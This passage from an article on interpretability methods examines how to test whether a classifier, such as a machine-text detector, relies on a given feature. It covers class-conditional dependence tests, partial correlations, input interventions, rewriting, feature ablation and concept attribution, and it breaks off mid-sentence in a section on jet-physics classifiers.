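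Westfall and Yarkoni recommend models that include the reliability of each measure. Psychologists can estimate reliability by asking several questions about the same thing, but there is no comparable way to measure a network's version of sentence length. The analyst can still calculate how low the control's reliability would have to be to explain the whole result. In the example, that reliability is $r_{fm}\, r_{m2} / r_{f2} = 0.72/0.9 = 0.8$. If mean sentence length is likely to capture 95% of the variance in the network's version, something else must account for part of the 0.68. If 80% is plausible, the result is no evidence that the detector uses commas.

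### Conditioning on the true class

Controlling for rivals also requires a list of them. Reimers, Runge and Denzler (2020), in *Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks*, tried to avoid this by controlling for the true class instead. They describe supervised learning as a causal graph, in which an arrow from one variable to another means that the first helps to determine the second:

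$$GT \to TS \to W \to P, \qquad GT \to \bar{X} \to P, \qquad GT \to X \overset{?}{\to} P.$$

The ground truth $GT$, which the class label represents, determines what the training set $TS$ and each new input look like. Training turns $TS$ into the weights $W$, and the network computes its prediction $P$ from $W$ and some properties of the input. $X$ is the statistic under test, and $\bar{X}$ is all properties independent of it. The open question is whether there is an arrow from $X$ to $P$ in the causal graph.

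The test for whether the statistic $X$ influences the prediction $P$ relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two variables are statistically dependent, either one causes the other or a third variable causes both. The prediction can't cause the statistic, because the network computes the prediction afterwards. The only third variable in the graph that causes both is the true class, $GT$. So if $X$ and $P$ still depend on each other among inputs of the same class, $X$ must influence $P$. The analyst doesn't need to measure or identify anything in $\bar{X}$.

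For a linear relationship, this test amounts to subtracting the class average from both the statistic and the output, then correlating the remainders. This is the within-class correlation from the earlier discussion of pooling, with a causal argument for treating it as evidence that the classifier uses the statistic.

The researchers checked the test on a network simple enough to inspect. Its task was to tell small images of a box from small images of a cross, with a little random noise added to each pixel. Seven 3-by-2-pixel patterns occur in the box but not in the cross, and any one of them can separate the classes. The network had a single 3-by-2 filter and kept only the filter's strongest response in each image, so it could use only one pattern. It classified every test image correctly, and the researchers could read the pattern it used from the filter's weights.

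Each of the seven statistics measured how well one pattern matched an image at its best-fitting place. The squared correlations between these statistics and the output ranged from 0.978 to 1.000. Given the true class, only the statistic for the pattern in the filter still depended on the output ($p < 0.001$). The other six had p-values between 0.38 and 0.98.

The result is clean partly because of the experiment's design. Within a class, the seven statistics vary only through independent pixel noise, so they are unlikely to be strongly correlated. The statistic is also almost exactly what the network computes. The right pattern even had the highest ordinary correlation, although a difference of 0.015 is too small to support a conclusion. In *Understanding Deep Learning*, Reimers (2023) acknowledges that he could validate the method's findings only for shallow classifiers, and that for deep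 networks he could show only that they were plausible and meaningful.

### Photographs of objects and birds

Reimers and colleagues tested two networks, ML-GCN and SRN, on ordinary photographs. Both networks give a score for each of 80 kinds of object. The statistical test also detects nonlinear dependence, and its threshold was $p < 0.001$. The table shows how many kinds of object each statistic passed the test for.

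| Statistic of the object | ML-GCN | SRN |
|---|---|---|
| Area | 73 | 69 |
| Vertical position | 51 | 54 |
| Top or bottom half | 25 | 32 |
| Direction from the centre | 24 | 31 |
| Horizontal position | 10 | 16 |
| Left or right half | 1 | 1 |

The last row is a useful check because ML-GCN trained on randomly mirrored photographs, so it had little reason to distinguish left from right, and the result is consistent with this. The vertical results are harder to interpret. Objects farther away usually look smaller and stand higher in the picture, so vertical position and area vary together within a class. A network that responded only to area could therefore also pass the test for vertical position. The researchers tested each statistic separately, so the results cannot rule this out.

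Failing the test is also weak evidence that the network doesn't use a statistic. Area failed for toasters and hairdryers, which the researchers suggest the network may recognise from context. But each appears in fewer than 75 photographs, compared with an average of 1,267 per kind of object, and a test on so few can easily miss a real dependence.

Another experiment used a network that distinguished white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. The size and colour of the yellow patches near the eyes and of the white throat markings all failed the test, with p-values from 0.33 to 0.45. The researchers conclude that these markings are not relevant to the network, but the test could not have shown this, because the markings are the main differences between the two species and conditioning on species removes those differences. For example, a network that answered "white-throated" whenever it detected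 any yellow would give the same answer for every bird of that species, so its output could not correlate with patch size within the species.

The better a classifier separates the classes, the less its output varies within them. If it gives 1 for every machine text and 0 for every human text, its output doesn't vary within either class, so no statistic can pass the test, whatever the classifier uses. This happens in the suppressor example, where the detector recovers the class perfectly by subtracting word length. Word length fails the test even though the detector depends on it.

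### Skin lesions

Reimers and colleagues also tested whether a neural network that classifies skin lesions uses the symmetry of a lesion's shape. The result was significant for seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth ($p = 0.022$), but not for melanoma, a dangerous cancer ($p = 0.632$). Dermatologists would expect the opposite, since asymmetry is a warning sign of melanoma.

A larger follow-up, *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features* (Reimers, Penzel and colleagues, 2021), reversed both results. It retrained networks of the same design and tested them on 10,015 images. Asymmetry passed for all nine melanoma networks and for none of the six keratosis networks. The studies used different dependence tests, so it is unclear how much of the change comes from the larger sample.

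The follow-up used three tests and went by the majority, because the choice of test matters. It covered 23 outputs, those of the 15 networks above and eight from a group of networks that separates eight diagnoses. The linear within-class correlation detected dependence on the number of visible skin structures for only four outputs, while a kernel test, which detects nonlinear dependence, did so for 20. The researchers suggest that many structures make a lesion harder to classify without counting towards any one diagnosis, an effect that a linear correlation would miss.

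They also tested four statistics that should hardly matter, such as the lesion's orientation in the picture and the image's number in the archive. By majority vote of the tests, these counted as used in three of 92 cases according to the paper's table, though its text gives two. By the kernel test alone, they counted as used in 12 cases, when its threshold of 1% should produce about one by chance. At that rate, we would expect about three of the kernel test's 20 positive results for skin structures to be false, so most of them stand. But the high rate shows why such a check should be run before trusting a test. The image number may also carry some information, since images from the same source have consecutive numbers.

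### What the class label leaves in place

The argument from the causal graph holds only if the class is the sole common cause of the statistic and the prediction. Under Reichenbach's principle, as set out in *Reality, Causality, and Quantum Theory* (2019), conditioning removes the dependence between two effects only if it is done on the complete common cause, meaning all their common causes together. The label "machine" is far from complete, because machine-written texts come from different language models and differ in genre and subject, all of which influence both sentence length and commas.

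Suppose that commas and sentence length correlate at 0.9 within both machine and human texts, and that the detector uses only sentence length. Commas then correlate with its output at 0.9 within each class and easily pass the test. The graph doesn't allow for such a statistic, because commas are neither the $X$ that the detector uses nor part of $\bar{X}$, which contains only properties independent of $X$. In the box-and-cross images, every rival pattern belonged in $\bar{X}$. For real statistics, a positive result means that the classifier uses the statistic or something that varies with it within a class.

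In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues (2023) applied the test to a network that judged from drone images whether a cauliflower was ready for harvest. Three of eight statistics passed: the date of the recording, the brightness of the image and the diameter of the head. But the image doesn't contain the date, and leaves cover the head. The network must have relied on something visible that varies with the date and the diameter, such as the size or shape of the leaves. Enlarging the head without disturbing the leaves would change neither the image nor the network's answer.

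The label is again too coarse, because it records only whether a plant is ready, and plants that are not ready range from small to almost ripe. Ripeness therefore remains a common cause of head diameter and visible leaves. Date and brightness also vary together, probably because of the weather, so the network may well use only one of them. An adjusted version of the model, which reversed answers that seemed unreliable, passed the test for brightness but no longer for date. The network could still use both, because a weaker dependence on date could have dropped below the threshold.

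The skin-lesion results for possible biases have the same weakness. The patient's age passed for 20 of the 23 outputs, though the networks received only pixels as input. Coloured patches next to the lesion passed for 22. These patches come from a study of moles in children, and every image with one shows a benign lesion. Benign-lesion images with patches therefore tend to differ from those without in the patient's age and in how they were photographed. A network could respond to these differences without using the patches.

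One improvement is to redefine the statistic so that it excludes information about the one it varies with. Reimers and colleagues point out that the length of a lesion's border also contains information on its area, so they measured the border as $4\pi A / L^2$, where $A$ is the area and $L$ the length of the border. This equals 1 for a circle of any size and is lower for ragged shapes. For text, commas per hundred words would similarly depend less on sentence length than commas per sentence.

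The analyst can also improve the test by conditioning on the other statistics. *Testing Conditional Independence in Supervised Learning Algorithms* (Watson and Wright, 2019) does this with *knockoffs*, artificial copies of a statistic that keep its relationships with the other statistics but carry no further information about the outcome. To test whether the detector uses the comma count, the analyst would train a model to predict the detector's output from all the statistics and check whether it predicts worse with the knockoff than with the real count. This accounts for nonlinear relationships and interactions that partial correlation misses. The list must still include the other statistics the detector might be using, measured the way the detector computes them.

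### A second network as the control

An analyst who cannot write down a formula for the rival feature can use another network as the control. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* does this with OSCAR, a four-step method for detecting reliance on a sensitive attribute such as sex. OSCAR compares the network under test with two others, one trained on balanced data and one trained to predict the attribute.

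1. Divide the images into regions, for example the squares of a grid or the areas in an atlas of the brain.
2. For each network and image, average the attribution scores in every region and rank the regions.
3. Take each region's median rank over all images. This gives one list of ranks per network.
4. Use the balanced network's list to predict each of the other two lists, and correlate the residuals.

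The result is a partial correlation across regions. All three networks may rank the middle of a face above the background, and controlling for the balanced network removes this shared pattern. If the residuals still correlate, the network under test gives more weight to the regions that reveal sex than the balanced one does.

The researchers created such shortcuts deliberately. One network learned to recognise blond hair from 4,975 blond women and 4,975 men with other hair colours, but only 25 blond men and 25 women with other hair colours. Others learned to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, or Alzheimer's disease in brain scans, from data in which the condition was similarly tied to sex. The partial correlations were 0.85 to 0.97 for faces, 0.76 to 0.92 for X-rays and 0.89 for brain scans.

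High partial correlations alone would not be convincing, because the balanced network's ranks are an imperfect control and can leave some of the unwanted correlation in place. But the researchers also trained networks on data with increasing shares of the rare combinations, up to 40% of the total. The partial correlation fell to around zero for X-rays and became negative for faces. If noise in the control had produced the high values, they should have stayed high here too. For X-rays, the ordinary correlation between the two lists barely changed, so the difference was visible only in the partial correlation.

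A probe could recover sex from the face networks' hidden activity almost equally well after training on the most skewed data and on balanced data (AUC 0.982 and 0.972, respectively, for one design). The networks therefore encoded sex whether or not they relied on it, while OSCAR's partial correlation followed the strength of the shortcut.

OSCAR can still confuse two properties in the same region. A network that relies on the lower half of a face might be using a beard, the shape of the jaw or a collar. As a further test, the researchers weakened the networks' activity in regions linked to sex and strengthened it in those linked to hair colour. In one face network, accuracy for the combination of sex and hair colour it classified worst rose from 21% to 75%. With shuffled maps, it stayed at 21% on average. In another design, it rose from 17% to 38%. For X-rays, worst-group accuracy rose by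 4 percentage points in one design and fell by 1 in the other. The evidence that OSCAR found regions that matter is therefore good for faces and weak for X-rays.

Its p-values come from shuffling the regions, and they are probably too small because neighbouring regions tend to have similar scores. Like integrated gradient correlation, the method needs each region to have the same meaning in every input, which is roughly true of cropped faces.

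### Inputs in which the rivals come apart

These controls all depend on inputs in which one statistic changes and the other does not. If sentence length and commas correlate at 0.9, sentence length accounts for 81% of the variance in commas, and only the remaining 19% can show whether commas have their own effect. Estimating that effect as precisely as for an uncorrelated statistic takes about five times as many texts, or about 50 times as many if the correlation is 0.99. At a correlation of 1, no number of texts is enough. *Significance tests of feature relevance for a black-box learner* (2021) likewise predicts that tests will miss fewer relevant features when those features are less correlated with the irrelevant ones.

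Before calculating anything, it therefore helps to select texts from a large collection so that long sentences with few commas, and short sentences with many, are as common as the usual combinations. This also reduces the error from an imperfect control. If the control has a reliability of 0.8, lowering the correlation between the statistics from 0.9 to 0.3 cuts the spurious partial correlation from 0.68 to 0.14.

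The selected texts may be unusual in other ways, however. Long sentences with few commas might come mostly from transcripts of speech, and short ones with many commas from recipes. The detector's output could then differ between the groups because of genre. Selecting within each genre would prevent this but leave fewer texts.

Penzel and Denzler had used the class-conditional test, but in *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients* (2025) they change the inputs instead. They cite a theorem that data on how variables vary together almost never determine what would happen if someone changed one of them. They also object that the earlier test gives only a yes or no, without showing how the prediction changes. Some rival statistics always vary together in existing texts, such as full stops and sentence length in a collection where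 every sentence ends in a full stop. To separate them, someone has to write texts in which they differ.

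## When does changing the input settle the question?

An *intervention* is a change that the analyst makes to an input or a network to see whether the output changes. Suppose someone shortens the sentences in $n$ texts and leaves everything else alone. If $x_i'$ is text $i$ after the edit, the average effect on the detector is

$$\hat\tau = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^n \big[ f(x_i') - f(x_i) \big].$$

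Changing an input can have a very different effect from what unedited texts suggest. The earlier detector uses sentence length but ignores commas. Its output is 0.9 higher on average for texts with a comma count one standard deviation higher, but adding the same number of commas to a text without lengthening its sentences doesn't change the output.

The analyst decides which texts get more commas, so genre, author and sentence length don't affect which ones do. Unlike the statistical controls, an intervention doesn't need a good list of rival statistics, provided that the edit changes only what it is meant to change. Most of the difficulties below come from that condition. The EEG perturbation maps and the scrambled haplotype matrices were also interventions, and other fields have developed their own.

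### Planting a pattern in random sequences

Some proteins attach to RNA, a chain of the letters A, C, G and U, at particular short patterns called motifs. In *Global importance analysis*, Koo, Majdandzic and colleagues (2021) trained one network for each of 244 experiments to predict from the letters how strongly a protein binds. To find out what a network had learned, they generated 1,000 random sequences of 41 letters, ran the network on them, wrote a pattern over the same positions in every sequence and ran the network again. The average change in the prediction is the *global importance* of the pattern. This is the $\hat\tau$ above, with random sequences in place of texts. Because the sequences are random, the effects of their other letters average out.

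One network predicted binding for RBFOX1, a protein whose motif is UGCAUG. Attribution scores had shown that a sequence with several imperfect copies of the motif could get a high prediction, which suggested that the number of copies mattered. To test this, researchers inserted one, two and three copies. Each copy raised the prediction by about the same amount, but two copies raised it less if they were very close together. When the researchers inserted each possible six-letter pattern, UGCAUG had the largest effect.

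For another protein, VTS1, attribution maps highlighted the motif whether a sequence's prediction was high or low. The team suspected that the motif's position in the folded RNA explained the difference. They designed sequences that fold into a stem with a loop at the end and placed the motif in either the stem or the loop. Predictions were higher when the motif was in the loop, although the network had received no information about folding beyond the sequence itself.

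In both cases, researchers used the attribution scores to form a guess, then tested it by planting patterns in the inputs. Koo and colleagues recommend this order because someone has to think of a pattern before planting it.

Planting a motif can also change other features of the sequence. The VTS1 motif the team planted, GCUGGC, has five Gs and Cs among its six letters, so planting it raises the share of those letters in the sequence. The team also found that extra Gs and Cs near one end of the sequence affected predictions in nearly all the experiments. They don't know why, but suspect a quirk of the laboratory procedure. Planting the same six letters in shuffled order would show how much of a motif's effect comes from its composition.

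The results hardly depended on which of seven methods the team used to generate the background sequences. But the training sequences were designed to be highly varied, so random sequences resembled them, whereas random words do not resemble a text. *TSPTFBS 2.0*, which applies the method to networks for plant DNA, instead inserts motifs into 1,000 sequences from the class that the protein does not bind. The equivalent for a text detector would be to insert the feature into real human texts.

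### Rewriting one attribute

Planting a motif is easy, but changing only the tone of a text is much harder. Language models can rewrite texts on request, but they usually change more than requested. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) studied how these extra changes affect measurements of reward models, the networks that score a chatbot's answers.

Researchers tested whether starting a film review with a vowel affects the reward a reward model gives it, which it almost certainly doesn't. They added typos, which lower the reward, only to the reviews that start with a vowel. They then asked the language model GPT-4o to make each review start with a consonant instead of a vowel, or the reverse, and change nothing else. GPT-4o nearly always corrected the typos as well. Here are the rewards for two examples from a version with typos in 30% of the words.

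| Review | Original | Rewritten | Rewritten back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starts with a vowel, has typos | −7.6 | −5.6 | −5.6 |
| Starts with a consonant, no typos | −5.2 | −5.2 | −5.1 |

Comparing the two originals, as a correlation across unedited reviews would, gives vowels an effect of $-7.6 - (-5.2) = -2.4$. Comparing each original with its rewrite gives −2.0 for the first review and 0 for the second, an average of −1.0. This estimate is still wrong, because the first rewrite removed the typos along with the vowel. Reber and colleagues therefore compare each rewrite with a second rewrite that reverses the vowel change. GPT-4o wrote both, so both lack typos, and the effects are 0 and −0.1, an average of −0.05. The full set of reviews showed the same pattern. With more typos, the first two estimates moved further below zero, while the third stayed close to zero.

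The correction works only if rewriting has the same side effects in both directions and those side effects do not interact with the attribute under test. Sentence length violates the first condition because a model tends to remove conjunctions when it splits long sentences and put them back when it rejoins them. A detector that counted only the word "and" would therefore seem to use sentence length, however many times the model rewrote the text.

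For several leading reward models, comparing unedited answers gave much larger estimates for the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness than double rewriting did, and smaller estimates for sentiment. Reber and colleagues conclude that reward models' well-known preference for long answers may be mainly an artefact of the data used to measure it.

Image editors have a worse version of this problem because they learn from data in which attributes are correlated. *Counterfactual Visual Explanation via Causally-Guided Adversarial Steering* (2025) describes an editor that put dark patches on some women's chins when it was used to make them older, since older men in the data often have beards. *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models* (2026) presents an editor that removes make-up when making a face male but keeps long hair, because the data include men with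 long hair. The paper treats this as a strength, since an editor that ignores such correlations produces implausible pictures, such as women with pasted-on beards. Following the correlations does make the pictures more plausible, but it also makes it harder to find out what a classifier uses, because the classifier may be reacting to the make-up.

Many image editors can also search for a small edit that changes the classifier's answer, and the analyst then looks at what changed. If the editor left the object alone and made a watermark more opaque, as in an example from Delzer and Bender, the classifier may rely on the watermark. *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations* (2026) points out that the edit may reflect the editor's biases as well as the classifier's. Measuring the same property in many edited images, then changing it by other means, would help distinguish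 the editor's biases from the classifier's.

### Disabling internal features

One can also switch off part of the network instead of editing the input. Shan and Mueller (2025) did this in *Measuring Mechanistic Independence* to compare ranking features by attribution with ranking them by correlation. They gave the language model Gemma-2-9B lists of names or professions and had it label each with a race, a gender or a level of education. The candidate features came from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses hidden activity as many features, only a few of which are active at once.

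They ranked the features in each layer by integrated gradients, and separately by the correlation of their activity with the demographic labels. Then they set the top 100 in each layer to zero and had the model label the lists again. To measure stereotyping, they calculated how far the labels for professions departed from an even spread over the four races:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_c P(c) \log \frac{P(c)}{R(c)},$$

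where $P(c)$ is the share of answers naming race $c$ and $R(c) = 1/4$. A value of 0 means an even spread. The table shows the results for features they had ranked on the task of assigning races to names.

| Features set to zero | Accuracy on names | Skew for professions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.949 | 0.910 |
| Top 100 by attribution | 0.929 | 0.599 |
| Top 100 by correlation | 0.952 | 1.125 |
| Features on both lists | 0.951 | 1.784 |
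| Attribution list without those | 0.931 | 0.615 |

Removing the attributed features reduced the skew by a third, while removing the correlated ones increased it by almost a quarter. The correlations failed to predict the direction of the effect, so someone who relied only on them to reduce stereotyping would have made it worse. The model still used features from both lists, by the definition of use in this article's first section, because removing either set changed its answers.

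The features in the last two rows of the table together make up the set in the second row, because every attributed feature is either on both lists or on the attribution list only. Removing the shared features raised the skew by 0.874, and removing the others lowered it by 0.295. Removing both groups together lowered the skew by 0.311, although the separate effects sum to an increase of 0.579. The effect of disabling a feature depends on which other features are still active, so a single number for a feature's effect can mislead.

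The order of the two lists reversed for education, where Shan and Mueller measured skew against US labour statistics. Removing the correlated features reduced the skew by 30.7%, while removing the attributed ones increased it by 75.5%, as the model shifted towards "bachelor's" whatever the profession. The benefit for race also depended on the question format and was small when the model had to write the label before the name.

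Removing features could also reduce skew by damaging the model, since a model that answered at random would have no skew. Here the model could clearly still tell the races apart, with an accuracy of 0.929 on names. Across all tasks, removing attributed features made the model's output about 30% more surprising to another language model, a sign of garbled text, compared with 4% for correlated features. For the race features in the table, the increase was only 3.4%, so general damage probably doesn't explain that result. Disabling 100 random features per layer would be a useful comparison.

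Disabling a hidden unit doesn't by itself establish that the detector uses a particular hand-designed statistic. If a unit correlates with sentence length and disabling it changes the output, the detector uses that unit, but the change could be due to something else the unit responds to.

### The derivative along a measured property

*Concept attribution* (Graziani, Andrearczyk and colleagues, 2020) combines a correlation with a small intervention inside the network. The paper applies this method to a network that recognises tumours in images of breast tissue with 92% accuracy, to find out whether it uses the size and texture of cell nuclei, as pathologists do.

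1. They computed each statistic, such as mean nucleus area, for 300 images in which people had outlined the nuclei.
2. They fitted a linear regression that predicts the statistic from the activity $h$ of a hidden layer. Its coefficients, scaled to length 1, form a vector $v$ that points in the direction in which the predicted statistic rises fastest.
3. For other images, they calculated how fast the output changes when the activity moves in that direction:

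$$S = v \cdot \frac{\partial f}{\partial h}.$$

4. They multiplied the regression's $R^2$ by the mean of $S$ over its standard deviation, and scaled the results so that the largest was 1 in size.

An older method, TCAV, does much the same for properties that are either present or absent. It reports the share of images with a positive derivative.

In the last layer they examined, $R^2$ was between 0.60 and 0.70 for nucleus area and three measures of texture, so the network encoded all four fairly well. Their final scores differed widely, from −1 for the similarity of neighbouring pixels to −0.53 for uniformity of texture, 0.10 for nucleus area and 0.27 for contrast. The derivative for area was positive in 34% of images, so it is hard to say that larger nuclei shift the network's output in either direction.

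The derivative of the output along a statistic's regression direction can show more than a unit–statistic correlation, because it can be zero for a statistic that the layer encodes but the output ignores. How much more it shows depends on the layer. Suppose one hidden unit holds sentence length $h_1$, another holds the comma count $h_2$, the two correlate at 0.9, and the output is $h_1$. The regression for commas gives $v = (0, 1)$, and the derivative is correctly 0. Now suppose the layer holds only sentence length. The best prediction of the comma count is $0.9\,h_1$, which after scaling gives the same direction as sentence length, so the derivative is 1 for both. The two statistics then differ only in $R^2$, which is 0.81 for the comma count and 1 for sentence length.

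Most layers have more units than the analyst has images, so Graziani and colleagues recommend a penalty on large coefficients. This stabilizes the fit but pulls $v$ towards units that merely correlate with the statistic. In the two-unit example, a very strong penalty turns $v$ into $(0.9, 1)/\sqrt{1.81}$, and the comma count gets a derivative of 0.67 even though the classifier doesn't use it.

Their experiment with handwritten digits shows the same weakness in a real network. The network distinguished zeros from ones, and its output correlated at 0.84 with a digit's elongation and at −0.96 with its perimeter. The two directions in the hidden layer were nearly opposite, 174 degrees apart, and the scores were 0.92 and −0.92. The derivatives agreed with the correlations and could not separate the two properties. A step along $v$ may also produce activity that no image would, so I would place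 this evidence between a probe and an edit of the image.

### Classifiers with a shortcut of known strength

Researchers can also plant a shortcut, like the alterations to bird photographs described earlier, at several strengths and check whether an explanation method tracks the network's growing reliance on it. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) did this for a method that scores a concept by covering it in images. For the concept "smiling", a vision-language model (a network that matches pictures to words) picks 50 smiling faces and locates the smile in each. A program then covers the smiles, and the score is the average drop in the classifier's output.

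The researchers first compared these scores with reference scores from regions outlined in advance. On faces, the rank correlation across three classifiers was between 0.42 and 0.62, compared with 0.19 to 0.32 for TCAV. But the reference scores also came from covering regions, which favors Hide and Seek, so they added a test with a known shortcut.

In one experiment, researchers trained 11 networks on images with a block of solid colour, one colour per class, in a fixed place. The share of training images with a block ranged from 0% to 100% across the networks, in steps of 10 percentage points. To measure reliance on the block, the researchers subtracted each network's accuracy on images with blocks from its accuracy on clean images. The more a network relies on the block, the lower this difference and the less the network should need real concepts, so the average size of its concept scores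 should also be lower. For Hide and Seek, the correlation between the difference and the average score size was 0.85 on faces and 0.82 on photographs of everyday scenes. For TCAV, the correlations were 0.27 and −0.42, neither distinguishable from zero.

This result is good evidence that covering regions measures something real about the classifier, and a reason for caution about derivatives along fitted directions. But it tests only the average over all concepts, so a method could pass and still rank smiling above eyeglasses when the classifier relies more on eyeglasses.

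Researchers also need to check that a network uses the feature it was supposed to learn. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) uses pictures of a small square on a larger one, whose brightnesses are correlated. Only the small square is relevant to the label, but the network learns to rely on the large one, which covers more pixels.

### Properties that cannot change alone

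Making a skin lesion more symmetric always changes something else about the image. The outline has to move, which usually changes the lesion's area or border length. Hide and Seek has a similar limit, because nobody can cover up a photograph's lighting.

An analyst can test whether a side effect of an edit explains the result by making the same change in several ways that have different side effects. For example, the analyst can make a lesion symmetric by extending its smaller half, which increases its area, or by trimming its larger half, which reduces it. If the classifier's output moves in the same direction both times, area is an unlikely explanation.

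| Edit | Mean sentence length | Full stops | Uses of "and" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split sentences at "and" | falls | rise | fall |
| Split sentences at semicolons | falls | rise | same |
| Turn some full stops into exclamation marks | same | fall | same |
| Replace "and" with "plus" | same | same | fall |

If both kinds of splitting lower the output and the other two edits don't change it, neither full stops nor "and" can easily explain the result. Capital letters still could, because every split adds one. To test this, a fifth edit would have to change the capital letters.

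With many edits, the analyst can fit a regression of the changes in output on the changes in the statistics:

$$\Delta f_i = \sum_k g_k\, \Delta s_{ik} + \text{error}.$$

Changing the input resembles the partial correlations of the previous section, but the analyst can design the edits so that the statistics do not change together. Edits cannot separate sentence length from sentences per word, because each determines the other in every text.

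### Inputs unlike anything in training

The classifier was probably not trained on faces with a black rectangle over the mouth, so covering a smile this way may change its output because of the rectangle rather than the missing smile. For this reason, Tokas and colleagues use seven kinds of filling, including blur, noise and a shift in colour, and choose the one that best removes the concept according to the vision-language model. Nagai, Murphy and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Interpretable and Generalizable AI in Regulatory Genomics*, warn that even a sound explanation method may give a misleading result if the network generalises poorly to altered sequences.

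An edit may change the network's output without showing how the network handles ordinary inputs. This is less of a concern when the edits are small, as in the EEG study, where the network remained almost as accurate on perturbed recordings. Sham edits, which change the input but not the feature being tested, also help. For the detector, the language model that makes the real edits could also paraphrase every text without changing its sentence length. The effect of sentence length would then be the difference between the detector's outputs on the edited and paraphrased texts.

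### Redundant features and results of zero

Tokas and colleagues also examined a network that outlines crop fields from two satellite images of the same place, taken at planting and at harvest. Covering areas of mixed cultivation in just one image had almost no effect, whichever image it was, but covering them in both had a large effect. The researchers infer that the network has learned that such land looks different in the two seasons. A simpler explanation is that the network needs to see these areas in only one of the images. Under either explanation, an analyst who had covered only one image would have wrongly concluded that the network ignores these areas in that image.

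As Nagai and colleagues put it, removing a feature tests whether the output needs it, and inserting it tests whether it is enough by itself. The two tests can disagree, for example when a detector's output is 1 or 0 and depends on long sentences and missing contractions.

| Rule for an output of 1 | Shorten sentences in texts with both signs | Lengthen sentences in texts with neither |
|---|---|---|
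| Either sign is enough | 0 | +1 |
| Both signs are necessary | −1 | 0 |

The detector uses sentence length under both rules, and under each rule one of the tests gives zero.

It is therefore easier to show that a detector uses a feature than to show that it doesn't. If shortening sentences changes the output clearly more than a sham edit does, and still does when the analyst shortens them in another way, the detector uses sentence length or something that no one has managed to separate from it. The evidence is stronger if shortening the sentences further changes the output more.

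An unchanged output is evidence that the network doesn't use a feature only if the output stays the same when the analyst removes the feature, when they insert it, and when they remove it together with its likely substitutes. The edits should be about as large as the differences between real texts, and the same procedure should find the feature in a network that is known to use it. Even then, the result only limits how large the average effect could be. If the changes in output have a standard deviation of 0.5 over 1,000 texts, the standard error is $0.5/\sqrt{1000} \approx 0.016$, and an average effect of up to about 0.03 in either direction remains possible.

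Large effects can also cancel, giving an average of zero. If the output is the product $s_1 s_3$ from the earlier example, raising $s_1$ raises the output in half of the texts and lowers it in the other half. This would be visible in the individual changes, which would vary much more than those from a sham edit.

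## What if the classifier uses something no listed statistic captures?

Edits and correlation profiles can only cover properties that someone has thought to test or measure. For example, the profile of disc-pg-gan left out the total number of minor alleles, a likely signal, and nothing in the profile showed that it was missing. An analyst cannot list every property of a text, but can measure how much of the classifier's output the listed properties fail to explain.

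### The unexplained share

The analyst splits the texts into two groups. On the first group, a regression learns to predict the detector's output $f$ from all the statistics together. On the second, the analyst compares the predictions $\hat f_i$ with the actual outputs:

$$U = \frac{\sum_i (f_i - \hat f_i)^2}{\sum_i (f_i - \bar f)^2} = 1 - R^2.$$

This is the *unexplained share*. It is 0 if the statistics predict every output exactly and 1 if they do no better than always guessing the average. The second group of texts is necessary because a regression with many inputs also fits chance patterns. With 300 texts and 284 statistics made of random numbers, a linear regression would explain about 95% of the variance in the outputs for the texts it was fitted to.

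A trained detector gives the same text the same output every time, so there is no noise to keep $U$ above zero. But $U$ also depends on the type of regression. If the output is the product $s_1 s_3$ from the earlier example, a linear regression leaves 100% unexplained even though both statistics are on the list. A flexible model, such as a random forest, is therefore worth fitting as well. If it explains much more, the difference comes from curved relationships and interactions. What remains unexplained comes from missing statistics or from having too few texts to fit the model well.

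The unexplained share can be small even when the list omits the statistic that matters most. Suppose the analyst's list contains commas $s_2$ and type-token ratio $s_3$ but not sentence length $s_1$, and the detector computes $f = s_1 + 0.3\,s_3$. The best linear prediction from the list is $0.9\,s_2 + 0.3\,s_3$, which leaves only $0.19/1.09$, or 17%, of the variance unexplained.

A large share shows that something is missing, but not what it is. The obvious next step is to look at the inputs for which the prediction fails. Particle physicists have turned this into a systematic search.

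### Searching thousands of statistics for a match

A W boson is a heavy particle that can decay into two quarks, which leaves a jet with two dense clusters of energy. Jets from a single quark or gluon usually have one. Physicists had designed good statistics for distinguishing the two kinds of jet, but in 2016 a team found that a network given images of the jets did slightly better than six of these statistics combined. In *Mapping Machine-Learned Physics into a Human-Readable Space*, Faucett, Thaler and Whiteson (2021) repeated the comparison on five million simulated collisions. The image network had an AUC of 0.9531, and a second network given only the six statistics had 0.9504. The gap was small but nine times its uncertainty. Either the image network made slightly better use of familiar ideas, or it used something that the six statistics don't capture.

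To find out, they needed to measure whether a statistic leads to the same decisions as the network. They defined the *average decision ordering* (ADO) of two functions $f$ and $g$ as the probability that both put a random pair of inputs, one from each class, in the same order:

$$\mathrm{ADO}[f, g] = P\Big( \big(f(x) - f(x')\big)\big(g(x) - g(x')\big) > 0 \Big).$$

Here $x$ comes from one class and $x'$ from the other. An ADO of 1 means that the two functions order every pair the same way, and 0.5 means that their orderings are unrelated. If the ADO is below 0.5, one can reverse the statistic and use 1 minus the value. Stretching the scale of either function does not change the ADO.

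Suppose two machine texts have detector outputs of 0.9 and 0.6 and mean sentence lengths of 25 and 22 words, while two human texts have outputs of 0.7 and 0.2 and lengths of 20 and 21. The detector and sentence length order three of the four machine-human pairs the same way and disagree on the second machine text and the first human text, so the ADO is 0.75. Sentence length separates these four texts perfectly, so it classifies them better than the detector does, but it does not reproduce the detector's decisions.

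The search works as follows.

1. Choose the statistic that has the highest ADO with the image network over all pairs.
2. Train a small network on the statistics chosen so far.
3. Collect the pairs that the small network and the image network order differently.
4. Choose the statistic with the highest ADO on those pairs alone.
5. Add it to the list and return to step 2, until the two networks order nearly all pairs alike.

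The candidates were 7,545 *energy flow polynomials*. Each one takes groups of cells in the jet image, multiplies the cells' shares of the momentum by the distances between the cells, and sums the products over all groups. The candidates differ in the number of cells per group, the distances included and the powers applied.

Starting from the six established statistics, the search chose

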